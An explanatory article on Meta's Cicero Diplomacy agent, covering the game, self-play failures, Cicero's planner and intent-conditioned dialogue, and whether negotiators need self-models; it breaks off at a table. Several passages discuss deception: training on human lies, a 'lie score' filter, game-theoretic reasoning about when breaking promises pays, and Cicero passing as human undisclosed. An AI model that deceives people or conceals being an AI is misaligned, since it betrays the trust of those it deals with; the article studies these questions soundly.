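# Meta's Cicero in Diplomacy and whether strategic dialogue needs a self-model

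## What are Diplomacy and Cicero?

Cicero is an artificial intelligence system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private before every move. Announced in November 2022, it was the first system to play the full game, including the negotiation, at the level of strong human players, and its opponents mostly took it for a person. Players need allies to do well in Diplomacy, so Cicero is a useful test case for the disputed claim that an agent which makes deals and alliances must represent itself, and in particular how far others trust it.

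### The game

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in the United States in 1959. The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War, and the players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Under Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008), every power starts with three centres except Russia, which starts with four, and the other twelve start empty. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre held. Once the empty centres are taken, usually within a few turns, players can gain centres only by taking them from each other.

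Diplomacy has no dice. Each turn begins with negotiation, which in the online version Cicero played takes place entirely in private messages between two players. Players can propose joint attacks, pass on rumours, threaten, or lie. Under the official rules, no agreement is binding, even in writing. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once, so players must decide whether to keep a promise before they know whether their partner has kept theirs.

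Negotiation matters in Diplomacy because all units are equally strong, so one unit attacking another alone fails. A second unit can give up its own move to *support* the attack, which then counts as two against one. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, and much of the bargaining in the game is over such support.

Suppose Russia has an army in Silesia, Germany has one next door in Munich, and Austria has one in Bohemia, which borders both. Germany wants Silesia and asks Austria for help. If Germany orders its army from Munich to Silesia and Austria orders its own to support that move, the attack outnumbers the defense two to one, and the Russian army has to retreat or leave the board. If Austria agrees but leaves its army idle, the attack fails and Germany has wasted a turn.

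The deal can also break from the German end. A support order works only when it names the very move that the supported unit makes. If Germany asks for help into Silesia and then marches to Tyrolia instead, Austria's order does nothing. Austria has spent its army's turn backing an attack that never came, and a German army now stands on the border of Vienna. (Wizards of the Coast use the same mismatch, Silesia in one order and Tyrolia in the other, to illustrate a support that fails.)

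Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that players seldom make headway against a neighbour alone. They therefore need agreements, but only one player can reach 18 centres, and a successful alliance brings its members closer to the point where one gains by attacking the other. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the main paper on Cicero, that an agent in this position has to allow for the risk that other players will not keep their word or will not trust the agent to keep its own.

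### Why self-play does not produce a good partner

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write text. Imitation learning trains a model on records of what people did, so that it predicts what a person would do in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent's opponents are copies of itself.

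Self-play produced the famous game-playing programs in chess, Go and poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, suitable self-play methods provably converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average to any opponent, however strangely that opponent plays. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how humans play and can learn without seeing a human game.

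That guarantee disappears once the players can gain by cooperating. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) gives language as the clearest example. If an agent and its copies invent their own way of communicating, it will almost certainly not be English. Their code may work perfectly well for them, but it will be useless with a human partner. More computing power does not help, since nothing in the game favours English over any other code.

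The same thing happens in "no-press" Diplomacy, where players submit orders but send no messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play, first for a two-player version, France against Austria. It beat top human players of that version, winning all 13 of its games as Austria and averaging 73% as France, the harder side. They then trained a DORA agent for the seven-player game and seated it among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games. DORA averaged 11% of the points, below the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would average.

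When the team reversed the seating and put one SearchBot among six DORAs, SearchBot averaged only 1.1%, so DORA had not simply learned to play badly. The support rule largely explains why each program did well among copies of itself. Two players may both want to attack a third, but if they differ over which unit attacks and which supports, their orders do not match and the attack fails. Either arrangement would work if everyone expected the same one. The team also trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start, and each of the two scored only about 3% to 8% among six copies of the other. Self-play had settled on a set of habits each time, and nothing tied those habits to the ones people have.

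SearchBot was only a stand-in for human players, so this is indirect evidence about people. Adding human data back supports the same conclusion, since an agent that started from a model of human play and improved on it by self-play averaged 36.3% against the same six SearchBots. In the 2022 no-press paper, the researchers went further and penalised their agent throughout training for straying too far from human play. Two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. By the autumn of 2022, then, machines had largely learned to play Diplomacy well without talk.

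An agent that only imitates people learns their conventions, but it is weak and easy to fool. Meta AI (2022) described a player who writes that they are glad the agent has agreed to move its unit out of Paris, when it has not. In the records of human games, messages like that appear almost only after a real agreement, so a model that has learned the pattern may well vacate Paris, however bad the move is. An agent that talks to people needs human data to be intelligible, but it also needs a way to judge whether the moves suggested in conversation are good.

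### Cicero in outline

Programs have negotiated in Diplomacy since the 1980s, but the early ones typically exchanged structured proposals in a fixed format. Cicero wrote free-form English, using a dialogue model, a planner and a set of message filters. The dialogue model was a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Meta trained it first on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do that turn, weighing how much a move would benefit the player against how likely people were to make it. It then chose Cicero's move in response and passed the dialogue model an *intent*, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. The dialogue model wrote candidate messages to fit the intent. For example, if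 the plan had Cicero entering Bulgaria with that player's support, a likely message was a request for the support. The filters discarded candidates that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan, or gave away too much to a rival. The planner ran again whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero played the move from the latest run.

### The league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation, compared with fifteen in the official rules for face-to-face play, so a whole game fitted into two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in total, or about 130 a game by Meta AI's count. Play stopped at the end of the game year 1908 if nobody had won by then. Each game year, starting with 1901, had a spring and an autumn turn, so a game had at most sixteen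 rounds of negotiation.

Most games end without an outright winner, and the league then divided the points by the square of each player's supply centres. If $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ holds, that player's share is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. Take a game that ends with five survivors on 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres. The squares add up to 250, so the leader receives 100/250, or 40% of the points, for holding 29% of the centres. The rule rewards being well ahead, and an outright winner takes everything.

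Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the 82 people it played. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as more than double the human average, which is true but a little flattering, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and every point Cicero won also lowered the average of the other six players. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result over 40 games.

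Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. In Brown and colleagues' full table, it placed tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game, where one good result is enough for a high average. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it came second to a player who averaged 35% over eleven games. It also won an eight-game, 21-participant tournament within the league.

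Meta did not tell the other players that there was an AI in their game, though the website carried a general notice that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players. Meta informed the participants after the experiment had ended. Brown and colleagues said they withheld the information because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because they expected players who knew to treat it differently. Earlier no-press experiments gave some support for that expectation, since several people said they had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. In the 2022 league, one player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in chat after a game, but no message sent during play suggested that anyone had identified it as an AI.

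The secrecy matters for any conclusion about trust, because opponents who trusted Cicero thought they were trusting a human. The site also hid usernames during play, so players could not recognise Cicero from earlier games. It therefore had no reputation to protect from one game to the next, and any trust had to develop within a single game.

The result alone does not show how much Cicero's success depended on its dialogue and how much on its planning. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating agents at the University of Southern California, raised this question within days of the announcement, in the news report *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). Later games with people, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), gave more reason for doubt about the role of dialogue.

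Over 40 games, Cicero asked strangers for help that they were free to refuse, and it finished well ahead of most of them. A human player in that position would keep track of who still believed them. Cicero's planner predicted what the other players would do, but whether it also represented how much they trusted it, or had to in order to play well, is a separate question. The answer depends partly on what counts as a self-model, which could be as little as a record of one's own next move.

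## What would it mean for a negotiator to need a self-model?

A self-model, here, is a representation that an agent has of itself and uses to guide its actions. A Diplomacy program that writes its orders to a log file has a record of itself, but the record is not a self-model if no part of the program reads it, because it then has no effect on how the program plays. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a set of criteria for evaluating agents built on language models, similarly counts a record as part of an agent's model of the world if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions.

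Even with that restriction, the definition covers everything from a note of one's next move to a lasting picture of oneself as a player. The claim that a negotiator needs a self-model is nearly trivial if such a note counts and very bold if only the lasting picture does, so it helps to divide the range into grades.

### Four grades

Take the Silesia deal again, with the agent playing Austria, which has promised to support Germany's attack.

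The lowest grade is an *own-plan representation*, in which the agent represents what it is about to do. Before the turn ends, Austria's program holds the order "Bohemia supports Munich to Silesia", and another part of the program can read it, for example to write Germany a message that agrees with it. The sign of this grade in a design is a stored plan that another component takes as input. If an engineer changes the plan, the messages should change too.

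With a *partner-expectation model*, the agent predicts what a partner expects it to do this turn. The difference from an own-plan representation is clearest when Austria intends to cheat. Suppose it has secretly agreed with Russia to let the attack fail, so its real order for Bohemia is to stay put. Germany still expects support, so it will waste its turn on the attack. The agent needs two descriptions of Austria's orders, the real one and the one Germany is counting on. A system with this model would make a second set of predictions about the agent's own moves, based on what the partner can see, and its planner would use them to predict the partner's moves.

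An agent with a *reputation model* also tracks how trustworthy others think it is and predicts how its actions will change that over time. Before breaking a promise to Germany, for example, Austria would consider that Germany had seen it keep three earlier ones, and that breaking this one would lose it German help for several turns. The sign of a reputation model is a quantity that persists from turn to turn, can differ between partners, changes when the agent keeps or breaks a promise, and affects which moves it chooses. Noticing that Germany has become hostile isn't enough, because that takes only a model of Germany, which doesn't have to connect the hostility to anything Austria did.

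The highest grade is an *integrated self-model*, a single lasting representation of the agent that its planning, speech and memory all share. In Austria's case, it would include Austria's promises to Germany and Russia, its real intentions and its standing with each of them. If an engineer changed one entry so that Germany no longer trusted Austria, then Austria's orders, messages and later account of what had happened should all change. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of architecture. Its self-model is a persistent record of the agent's identity, goals, competence, uncertainty, relationships and history, which the agent would consult before acting and update afterwards from evidence whose source can be traced.

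*Agentic Cognitive Depth* lists the self-model and the model of other agents as separate components, and limits the self-model to the agent's capabilities, the boundaries of its knowledge and its uncertainty. It rates the self-models of current language-model agents as "fragmentary" and their models of others as "implicit and partial". Reputation is hard to assign to either component, because how far Germany trusts Austria is a fact about both Germany's beliefs and Austria. Part of the dispute over whether negotiators need self-models comes from this ambiguity.

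### The argument from trust

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind, holds a broad version of the claim. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, argued that ever more efficient self-models were a precondition for complex societies, because they made social cognition and cooperative behaviour possible. He was writing about the evolution of brains. For a negotiating agent, the argument could run as follows:

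1. The agent cannot do well without help from other players.
2. Other players will help only if they expect the agent to do what it has promised.
3. An agent that plans well must therefore predict those expectations, and predict how its own acts will change them.
4. The expectations are about the agent, so an agent that predicts them represents itself.

Diplomacy's support rule makes the first premise hard to deny. The second is partly true. Austria may support a German attack simply to weaken Russia, whatever it thinks of Germany's honesty. Trust matters most when helping makes the helper vulnerable, as when Austria leaves its own border undefended to send an army to Germany's aid.

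The third and fourth premises are the doubtful ones. Judging them requires a more exact idea of what the other players' expectations are and how a single act changes them.

### Reputation as a calculation

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) presents standard economic models of trust between parties who cannot bind each other. In these models, one agent has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and the second agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions. The second agent therefore benefits from behaving reliably for a while to build a reputation, and in some situations it later benefits from exploiting that reputation.

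Suppose Germany thinks Austria is equally likely to be faithful, keeping 95% of its promises, or an opportunist, keeping 60%. At the start, Germany should expect Austria to keep a promise with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775.

Austria now keeps a promise. Faithful players do that more often than opportunists, so Germany should raise its estimate that Austria is faithful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new value:

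$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

If Austria breaks the promise instead, the chances of a break, 5% and 40%, take the place of the chances of keeping it:

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{broken}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.11$$

Given these figures, after Austria keeps a promise, Germany assigns a probability of 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.60, or about 0.81, to Austria keeping the next one. After a broken promise, the probability is about 0.64.

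A kept promise multiplies the odds that Austria is faithful by about 1.6, while a broken one divides them by 8. After a single break, Austria would have to keep five promises in a row before Germany again thought it more likely faithful than not. That is a long time in a game of at most sixteen rounds, like those in Cicero's league.

An agent that runs this calculation about itself has a reputation model. Suppose Germany will leave its border with Austria unguarded only while it puts the chance of a kept promise at 0.70 or higher. Austria can work out that one break would lower Germany's estimate from 0.775 to 0.64 and close the border. Austria would then have to keep three promises, presumably about smaller matters, to bring the estimate back above 0.70. It can compare that loss with what it would gain from the break. If only two turns remain, Austria has no time to repair the damage, but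 it also has little future cooperation to lose, so this may be the time to break the promise.

The example simplifies by treating the two types as fixed. A real opportunist who knew that Germany was keeping count would behave well for most of the game. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses what happens when the player with the reputation reasons this way. In its game, one firm has a monopoly in a series of markets, and a different competitor decides whether to enter each market in turn. If the competitor stays out, the monopolist earns $a$, which is greater than 1. If the competitor enters, the monopolist can give way and earn nothing, or fight a price war and lose 1. The competitor gains $b$, a number between 0 and 1, if the monopolist gives way, and loses $1-b$ if the monopolist fights.

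The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that if everyone were rational and knew the payoffs, a monopolist would not fight early to frighten off later competitors, though it might be expected to. In the last market, the monopolist has nobody left to frighten, so it will give way. A fight in the second-to-last market therefore cannot change what happens in the last one, so the monopolist will give way there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

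Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt can reverse this result. They supposed that the monopolist might be a "strong" type that benefits from fighting. Its reputation is the probability that competitors currently assign to its being strong. With $b = 1/2$, a starting reputation of 1/10, and twenty markets, the first seventeen competitors stay out. A weak monopolist would certainly fight any of the first sixteen, because giving way would reveal it as weak and all later competitors would enter. The eighteenth competitor enters, and a weak monopolist then fights with probability 1/3. If it fights, its reputation rises from 1/10 to 1/4. Even a starting reputation of 1/1000 keeps competitors out while more than ten markets remain.

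Both types would fight in the early markets, so competitors could not learn from a fight there which type they faced. Similarly, if an opportunist would keep its word in the opening turns anyway, Germany should learn less from an early kept promise than the step from 0.50 to 0.61 suggests.

The weak monopolist's best move depends on its reputation and on how many markets are left, which is the kind of dependence the third premise describes. The parallel with Diplomacy is loose, because the monopolist wants to look tough and makes no promises. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) studied a closer case, reputations for honesty among players who make promises and are then tempted to break them.

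### Where the argument can fail

The strong monopolist fights every time. It doesn't need to know its reputation or how many markets are left, yet competitors avoid it just as they avoid a weak monopolist that calculates. A Diplomacy player with a fixed policy of keeping its word is similar. If Germany starts with the beliefs in the example, five kept promises raise the probability that the player is faithful from 0.50 to 0.91. Germany does all the updating, while the player only has to do what it said it would do. An own-plan representation is enough for that.

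An agent can follow an honest policy without representing trust, though its designer may have had to think about it. The designer can work out once that honesty is advantageous and build an agent that never considers the matter. *Position* (2024), a critique of the tests researchers use for theory of mind (the ability to represent what others believe and want) in language models, makes a more general form of this point. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, which concerns how accurately an agent predicts others, from functional theory of mind, which concerns how well it acts when interacting with them. It adds that an agent's policy does not necessarily require a model of the others at all.

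A player with a fixed policy of honesty will miss a betrayal that would have won the game. It also cannot tell whether a partner believes it, so it will sometimes rely on support that never comes. A simple rule such as "help whoever helped last turn" would reduce the second problem, also without estimating trust.

Such rules can achieve only so much. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that may be in one of several hidden situations that look the same to it. The paper proves that if two of these situations call for different actions, an agent that comes close enough to optimal play in both must have something different in its memory when it reaches that point. In Diplomacy, two games might arrive at the same board position, though Austria has kept its word to Germany in the first and broken it twice in the second. If the same order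 is best in both, Austria doesn't need to remember anything. But if a plan that relies on German support is best in the first game and disastrous in the second, a nearly optimal Austria has to remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

The size of the trace required depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong order loses Austria 4 points, Austria's play is never more than 1 point worse than the best possible, and later rewards are not discounted. If the position comes up in every game, the theorem requires Austria's memory in the two cases to differ by at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the position is certain to come up in only half of the games, the theorem requires no difference at all. The result applies to trust only by analogy, because Yamin and colleagues assume a hidden situation that stays fixed, while a partner's trust changes during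 the game.

The trace doesn't have to be a self-model either, which is the weakness of the fourth premise. Austria's memory might hold a list of old orders, or just the entry "Germany: hostile". That entry lets Austria predict that Germany will refuse to help, without representing that Germany refuses because it distrusts Austria. This is enough for an agent that only reacts, but not for one that has to choose between keeping and breaking a promise by predicting how each would affect German behaviour three turns later. That agent needs something that links its own conduct to Germany's future treatment of it, which is most of a reputation model.

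The argument from trust is therefore persuasive about an agent that plans several turns ahead and is willing to break promises when doing so is to its advantage. It has little force for an agent that always keeps its word or looks only one turn ahead.

### Standards from outside game theory

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby, is the best-known attempt to prove in general that competent systems must contain models. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are.

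In their proof, Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that, in the same state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards whichever is already more common, so an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes within a state. It may still mix actions that all lead to the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. It therefore follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby counted such a rule as a model of the system.

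That is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby allowed that a more complicated regulator might do equally well without being a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule might assign the same action to every state, and it is hard to see how such a rule models anything. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every successful regulator, but it shows only that an observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, the theorem applies to a doorstop that holds a door open, and an observer can credit the doorstop with a single belief that never changes.

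Virgo and colleagues note that their theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, and that even then the model is of the environment. Proving that every good regulator has a model therefore does not prove that it has a self-model.

Richens and colleagues have a theorem of their own with stricter conditions and a stronger conclusion. It concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of several steps. From such an agent's choices between goals, they showed, one can work out the probabilities with which its actions change the environment. If the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps and its success rate is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the estimate of a probability $P$ is off by no more than

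$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.10 for a fifty-fifty event, 51 steps and a shortfall of at most 4%. A proof also shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

If the other players are part of the environment, the chance that Germany helps Austria after Austria has lied to it is one of the probabilities in question. An agent that could pursue many long-range goals in Diplomacy would have to encode that chance somehow. This is probably the best support the third premise can get from this kind of mathematics, but it has gaps. The theorem needs an agent with a range of goals, and a player that cares only about its score has one. The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe its environment fully, and nobody can observe trust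 directly, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability. Finally, Richens and colleagues proved that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it, as the definition of a self-model requires.

Metzinger's account sets a higher standard. He defines a self-model as a consistent internal model that a system has of itself as a whole, which is close to the integrated grade. He adds that in humans much of this model is *transparent*, meaning that the person cannot recognise it as a model. For example, some people who have lost an arm still feel it and have the impression that they can move it at will. On Metzinger's account, the brain's model of the body still contains the arm, and the person experiences it as an arm rather than as part of a model. *Precis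 of Being No One* also describes ordinary experience of the world as transparent.

Transparency is part of Metzinger's theory of consciousness, but a negotiator does not obviously need it. If anything, an agent would plan better if it treated its estimate of Germany's trust as an estimate that might be wrong. Metzinger separates consciousness from function to some extent, since he holds that parts of the self-model can be unconscious and still function. The four grades concern only what a self-model does, so reaching the highest grade would not show whether an agent has experiences.

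A robot shows how a self-model can function without raising the question of consciousness. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University described a four-legged machine that worked out the shape of its own body. It moved, recorded its sensor readings, and generated fifteen candidate models of how its parts might fit together. It then chose a movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since the result would rule out the most candidates. After sixteen rounds, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the engineers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new gait.

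The robot kept a lasting model of itself, corrected it with evidence, and used it to plan. A reputation model would have to do the same for the agent's standing among other players. That standing would be harder to model than a robot's limbs because it changes with what the other players expect the agent to do next.

### Needed, useful, or likely to arise

The word "needs" can cover three claims, and they call for different evidence.

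If a negotiator literally needs a self-model, then no agent could negotiate well without one. A single agent that did so would refute this claim, so whether it holds depends on what counts as negotiating well and which grade of self-model is meant. The player that always keeps its word may well show that decent results are possible without a reputation model, but it does not show that the best possible results are.

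A weaker claim is that a self-model is useful. Robots can recover from damage without one, by trial and error, but this generally takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests, compared with sixteen for the Cornell machine. A Diplomacy player has even less room to experiment, because it cannot repeatedly betray its allies to see how they react. Showing that a self-model is useful requires comparing agents that differ only in whether they have one, as some later experiments with negotiating agents have tried to do.

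The remaining claim is that self-models are likely to arise in training even if nobody designs them in. There is good evidence for a related claim. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, to predict the joint behaviour of simple simulated agents that respond to one another. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of each agent's hidden state. The researchers could read such estimates from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and found a separate region of that activity for each agent. When they replaced one agent's estimate with the estimate from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way towards what the other history implied. This kind of steering did not work well in some of the other systems they tried.

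Part of the explanation may be that separate estimates require fewer dimensions. For two agents with three hidden states each, where one agent chooses among three actions, a joint estimate can take up to 26 dimensions, while separate estimates need at most 10. Training on interaction can therefore produce distinct models of the participants without anyone specifying them. But the network in these experiments only observed the interaction. It made no moves or promises, and the agents it predicted had no beliefs about it.

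## How did Cicero tie its messages to its own planned moves?

A language model trained on Diplomacy chat learns to write what players write, including lies. Writing as Austria in a friendly conversation with Germany, it may well offer support into Silesia whether or not Austria is going to give it. Cicero's designers dealt with this by adding planned moves to the model's input. To train such a model, they had to work out which moves each message was about, for millions of old messages.

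### What the dialogue model read

The dialogue model wrote one message at a time, from one player to another. It learned by predicting the messages in the human games, apart from some 20,000 that the team held back for checking. For each message, it received the following as text:

- the sender's conversations with all six other players up to that moment
- the current position, and the orders that all players had given on earlier turns
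- the players who had voted for a draw, if the site showed this
- the game's settings, such as the length of a turn and the scoring system
- the sender's skill rating, from 1 to 5
- the sender's country, the current turn, and the time since the last message
- an intent, consisting of planned orders for the sender and the recipient

The skill rating let the team ask for better-than-average play. During games they always set it to 5, which represented roughly the top fifth of players.

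The whole input was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Emily Dinan, one of the developers, wrote on Reddit in December 2022, using the team's shared account MetaAI_Official, that the models typically had room for only a few turns of dialogue, so a promise from early in the game eventually dropped out.

The record of Cicero's own messages also sometimes included messages it hadn't written. Before Cicero wrote its first message of a game, the team inserted two expert-written messages to other players into its history, so that the model would copy their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the opening Cicero wrote with these messages in its history 73% of the time.

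Without the intent, the model could imitate what a strong human might say in the position, but it had no information about Cicero's planned moves.

### What counts as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, in the current turn and some later turns, if they exchanged no more messages.

Suppose Germany writes to Austria, "Can you support Munich to Silesia?" If the conversation stopped there on good terms, Germany would probably order Munich to Silesia and Austria would probably order Bohemia to support it. The intent of the message is those orders and the orders for the two countries' other units. If Austria had offered the support instead, its message could have the same intent, because the definition depends only on what the players would do.

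The team considered richer intents that would also have specified a message's tone, the moves it should focus on, or the moves of third parties. They decided against these because richer intents would have been harder to identify in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the language model inputs unlike those it had trained on.

### How the team labelled old messages

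The records of human games contain messages and orders, but no intents. The simplest substitute would be the orders the two players submitted at the end of the turn. This substitute is often wrong, because players lie and change their minds.

Suppose a human playing Austria promised to support Germany into Silesia and then left their army idle. If the promise were labeled with Austria's real order, the dialogue model would learn that a player who plans to stay idle promises support. With enough such examples, it would learn to lie whenever lying suited the plan.

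The team therefore trained another model to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. For each message, the model received the conversation only up to that point, so a later change of plan could not affect the label. In one example from the paper, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France answers that its unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The label for England's question is still support for the French unit staying in Belgium, because that is what England asked about.

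The team also made every conversation look as if it had ended in agreement by inserting the line "I've entered those orders" from each player after the message in question. This made the labelling model more likely to predict the orders under discussion, when it might otherwise have predicted that the recipient would refuse a request. The model used all of the sender's conversations to label the sender's orders, but only the conversation between the two players to label the recipient's, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

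Lies were still a problem, since a labelling model that had trained on many broken promises might label a promise of support with an attack. Nobody had marked the lies in the human games, so the team looked for them indirectly. A player who has just been deceived is likely to complain. Brown and colleagues used a dialogue model without intents to estimate how likely such a complaint was at the start of the next turn, and called the result a *lie score*:

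$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the dialogue of the turn, $s_{t+1}$ is the position after it, and $M$ is a set of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". For each pair of players, the formula adds up the probabilities that player $i$ would send player $j$ one of these accusations. The score is the highest total for any pair, and it doesn't require that anyone complained in the actual game. If Germany had a 3% chance of sending Austria one accusation and a 1% chance of sending another, and no other pair had a higher total, the score would be 0.04.

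The team removed the highest-scoring 5% of turns from the labelling model's training data. This rough filter would tend to miss lies that the victim had no reason to notice, and it could remove honest misunderstandings that looked like betrayals.

The dialogue model still trained on the lies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that Cicero's designers excluded deceptive training data, but they did so only for the labelling model. The human Austria's false promise could remain in the dialogue model's training data, but its label would now normally show Austria supporting Germany into Silesia. The dialogue model therefore learned to write that promise when the intent contained that support, so even a lie could help teach it to describe the orders it was given.

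To test the labels, the team read 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one referred to. For example, for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" they wrote an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A prediction counted as correct if it contained those orders. A basic labelling model was right for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model that had already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the suspected lies raised it to 97%.

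The last gain amounts to about eight messages, so the evidence that removing lies helped is weak. The test also checked only the orders that a message referred to, but an intent contains an order for every unit the two players have, and the labelling model had to guess the rest.

### How Cicero chose an intent during play

During a game, Cicero first chose an intent and then wrote a message to fit it. It used a different method to choose each part of the intent: its own moves for the current turn, the recipient's moves for that turn, and both players' later moves.

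The planner chose one set of orders for Cicero each turn, and those orders went into the intent. Noam Brown, another developer, wrote in the Reddit session that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take". By design, the same orders went into the intent for every conversation. If Cicero was playing Austria and planned to support Germany into Silesia, the intent included that support even when Cicero wrote to Russia.

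Because the league's games moved quickly, the team used a separate machine for the conversation with each player, and these machines worked independently. A message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to Russia, so the message to Russia could be based on a slightly older plan.

Cicero looked for moves that the recipient might plausibly make this turn and that would be good for Cicero. A set of moves counted as plausible if it was at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely set, both under the planner's predictions and under those of an imitation model that predicted the intent of a human player's next message. Of the plausible sets, Cicero chose the one that gave it the highest expected score, assuming that it carried out its own plan. If no set was plausible, it used the imitation model's most likely prediction.

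Suppose Cicero, as Austria, plans to support Munich to Silesia. The planner gives a 60% chance that Germany's army stays in Munich, a 30% chance that it attacks Silesia, and a 4% chance that it moves to Tyrolia. The cut-off is a tenth of 60%, or 6%, which rules out Tyrolia. Suppose the other two moves also pass the second test, and Cicero's expected final share of the points is 18% if Germany stays and 21% if it attacks. The intent then includes the attack, even though Germany is twice as likely to stay, and Cicero will probably write to encourage the attack.

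An intent therefore combined Cicero's actual plan for itself with a proposal for the recipient. The planner also produced the good advice that Cicero gave. On Reddit, ClayStep noticed that the language model suggested good moves to people and asked MetaAI_Official whether it could choose Cicero's own moves too. David Wu of the Meta team replied that the planner had found the suggested moves and passed them to the language model in the intent.

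An intent also covered both players' orders for the next turn on which units could move, along with any retreats and new units in between. An intent in autumn 1902, for example, included orders for spring 1903. Instead of planning these later orders, Cicero used its imitation model to predict them from human games, given the orders chosen for the current turn. Brown and colleagues explain that the choice of later moves mattered less because the future position was so uncertain, and that skipping the planning saved time.

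As a result, Cicero's statements about the current turn meant something different from its promises about later turns. Suppose it writes to Germany, "Support me into Galicia now, and I'll support you into Warsaw in the spring." Cicero has already chosen the move into Galicia and will make it unless it changes its plan. The offer of support into Warsaw is only something a human player would be likely to do. The planner has not decided to support Germany in the spring or checked whether it would be a good idea. When spring comes, the planner will choose Cicero's moves, and the promise will affect that choice only as part of the conversation that the models take as input.

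Alliances depend heavily on trading help now for help later. Cicero planned only the immediate part of such a trade.

### One position, three plans

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the intent affected Cicero's messages in a position where it played England. They gave the dialogue model three plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each.

| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
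|---|---|---|---|
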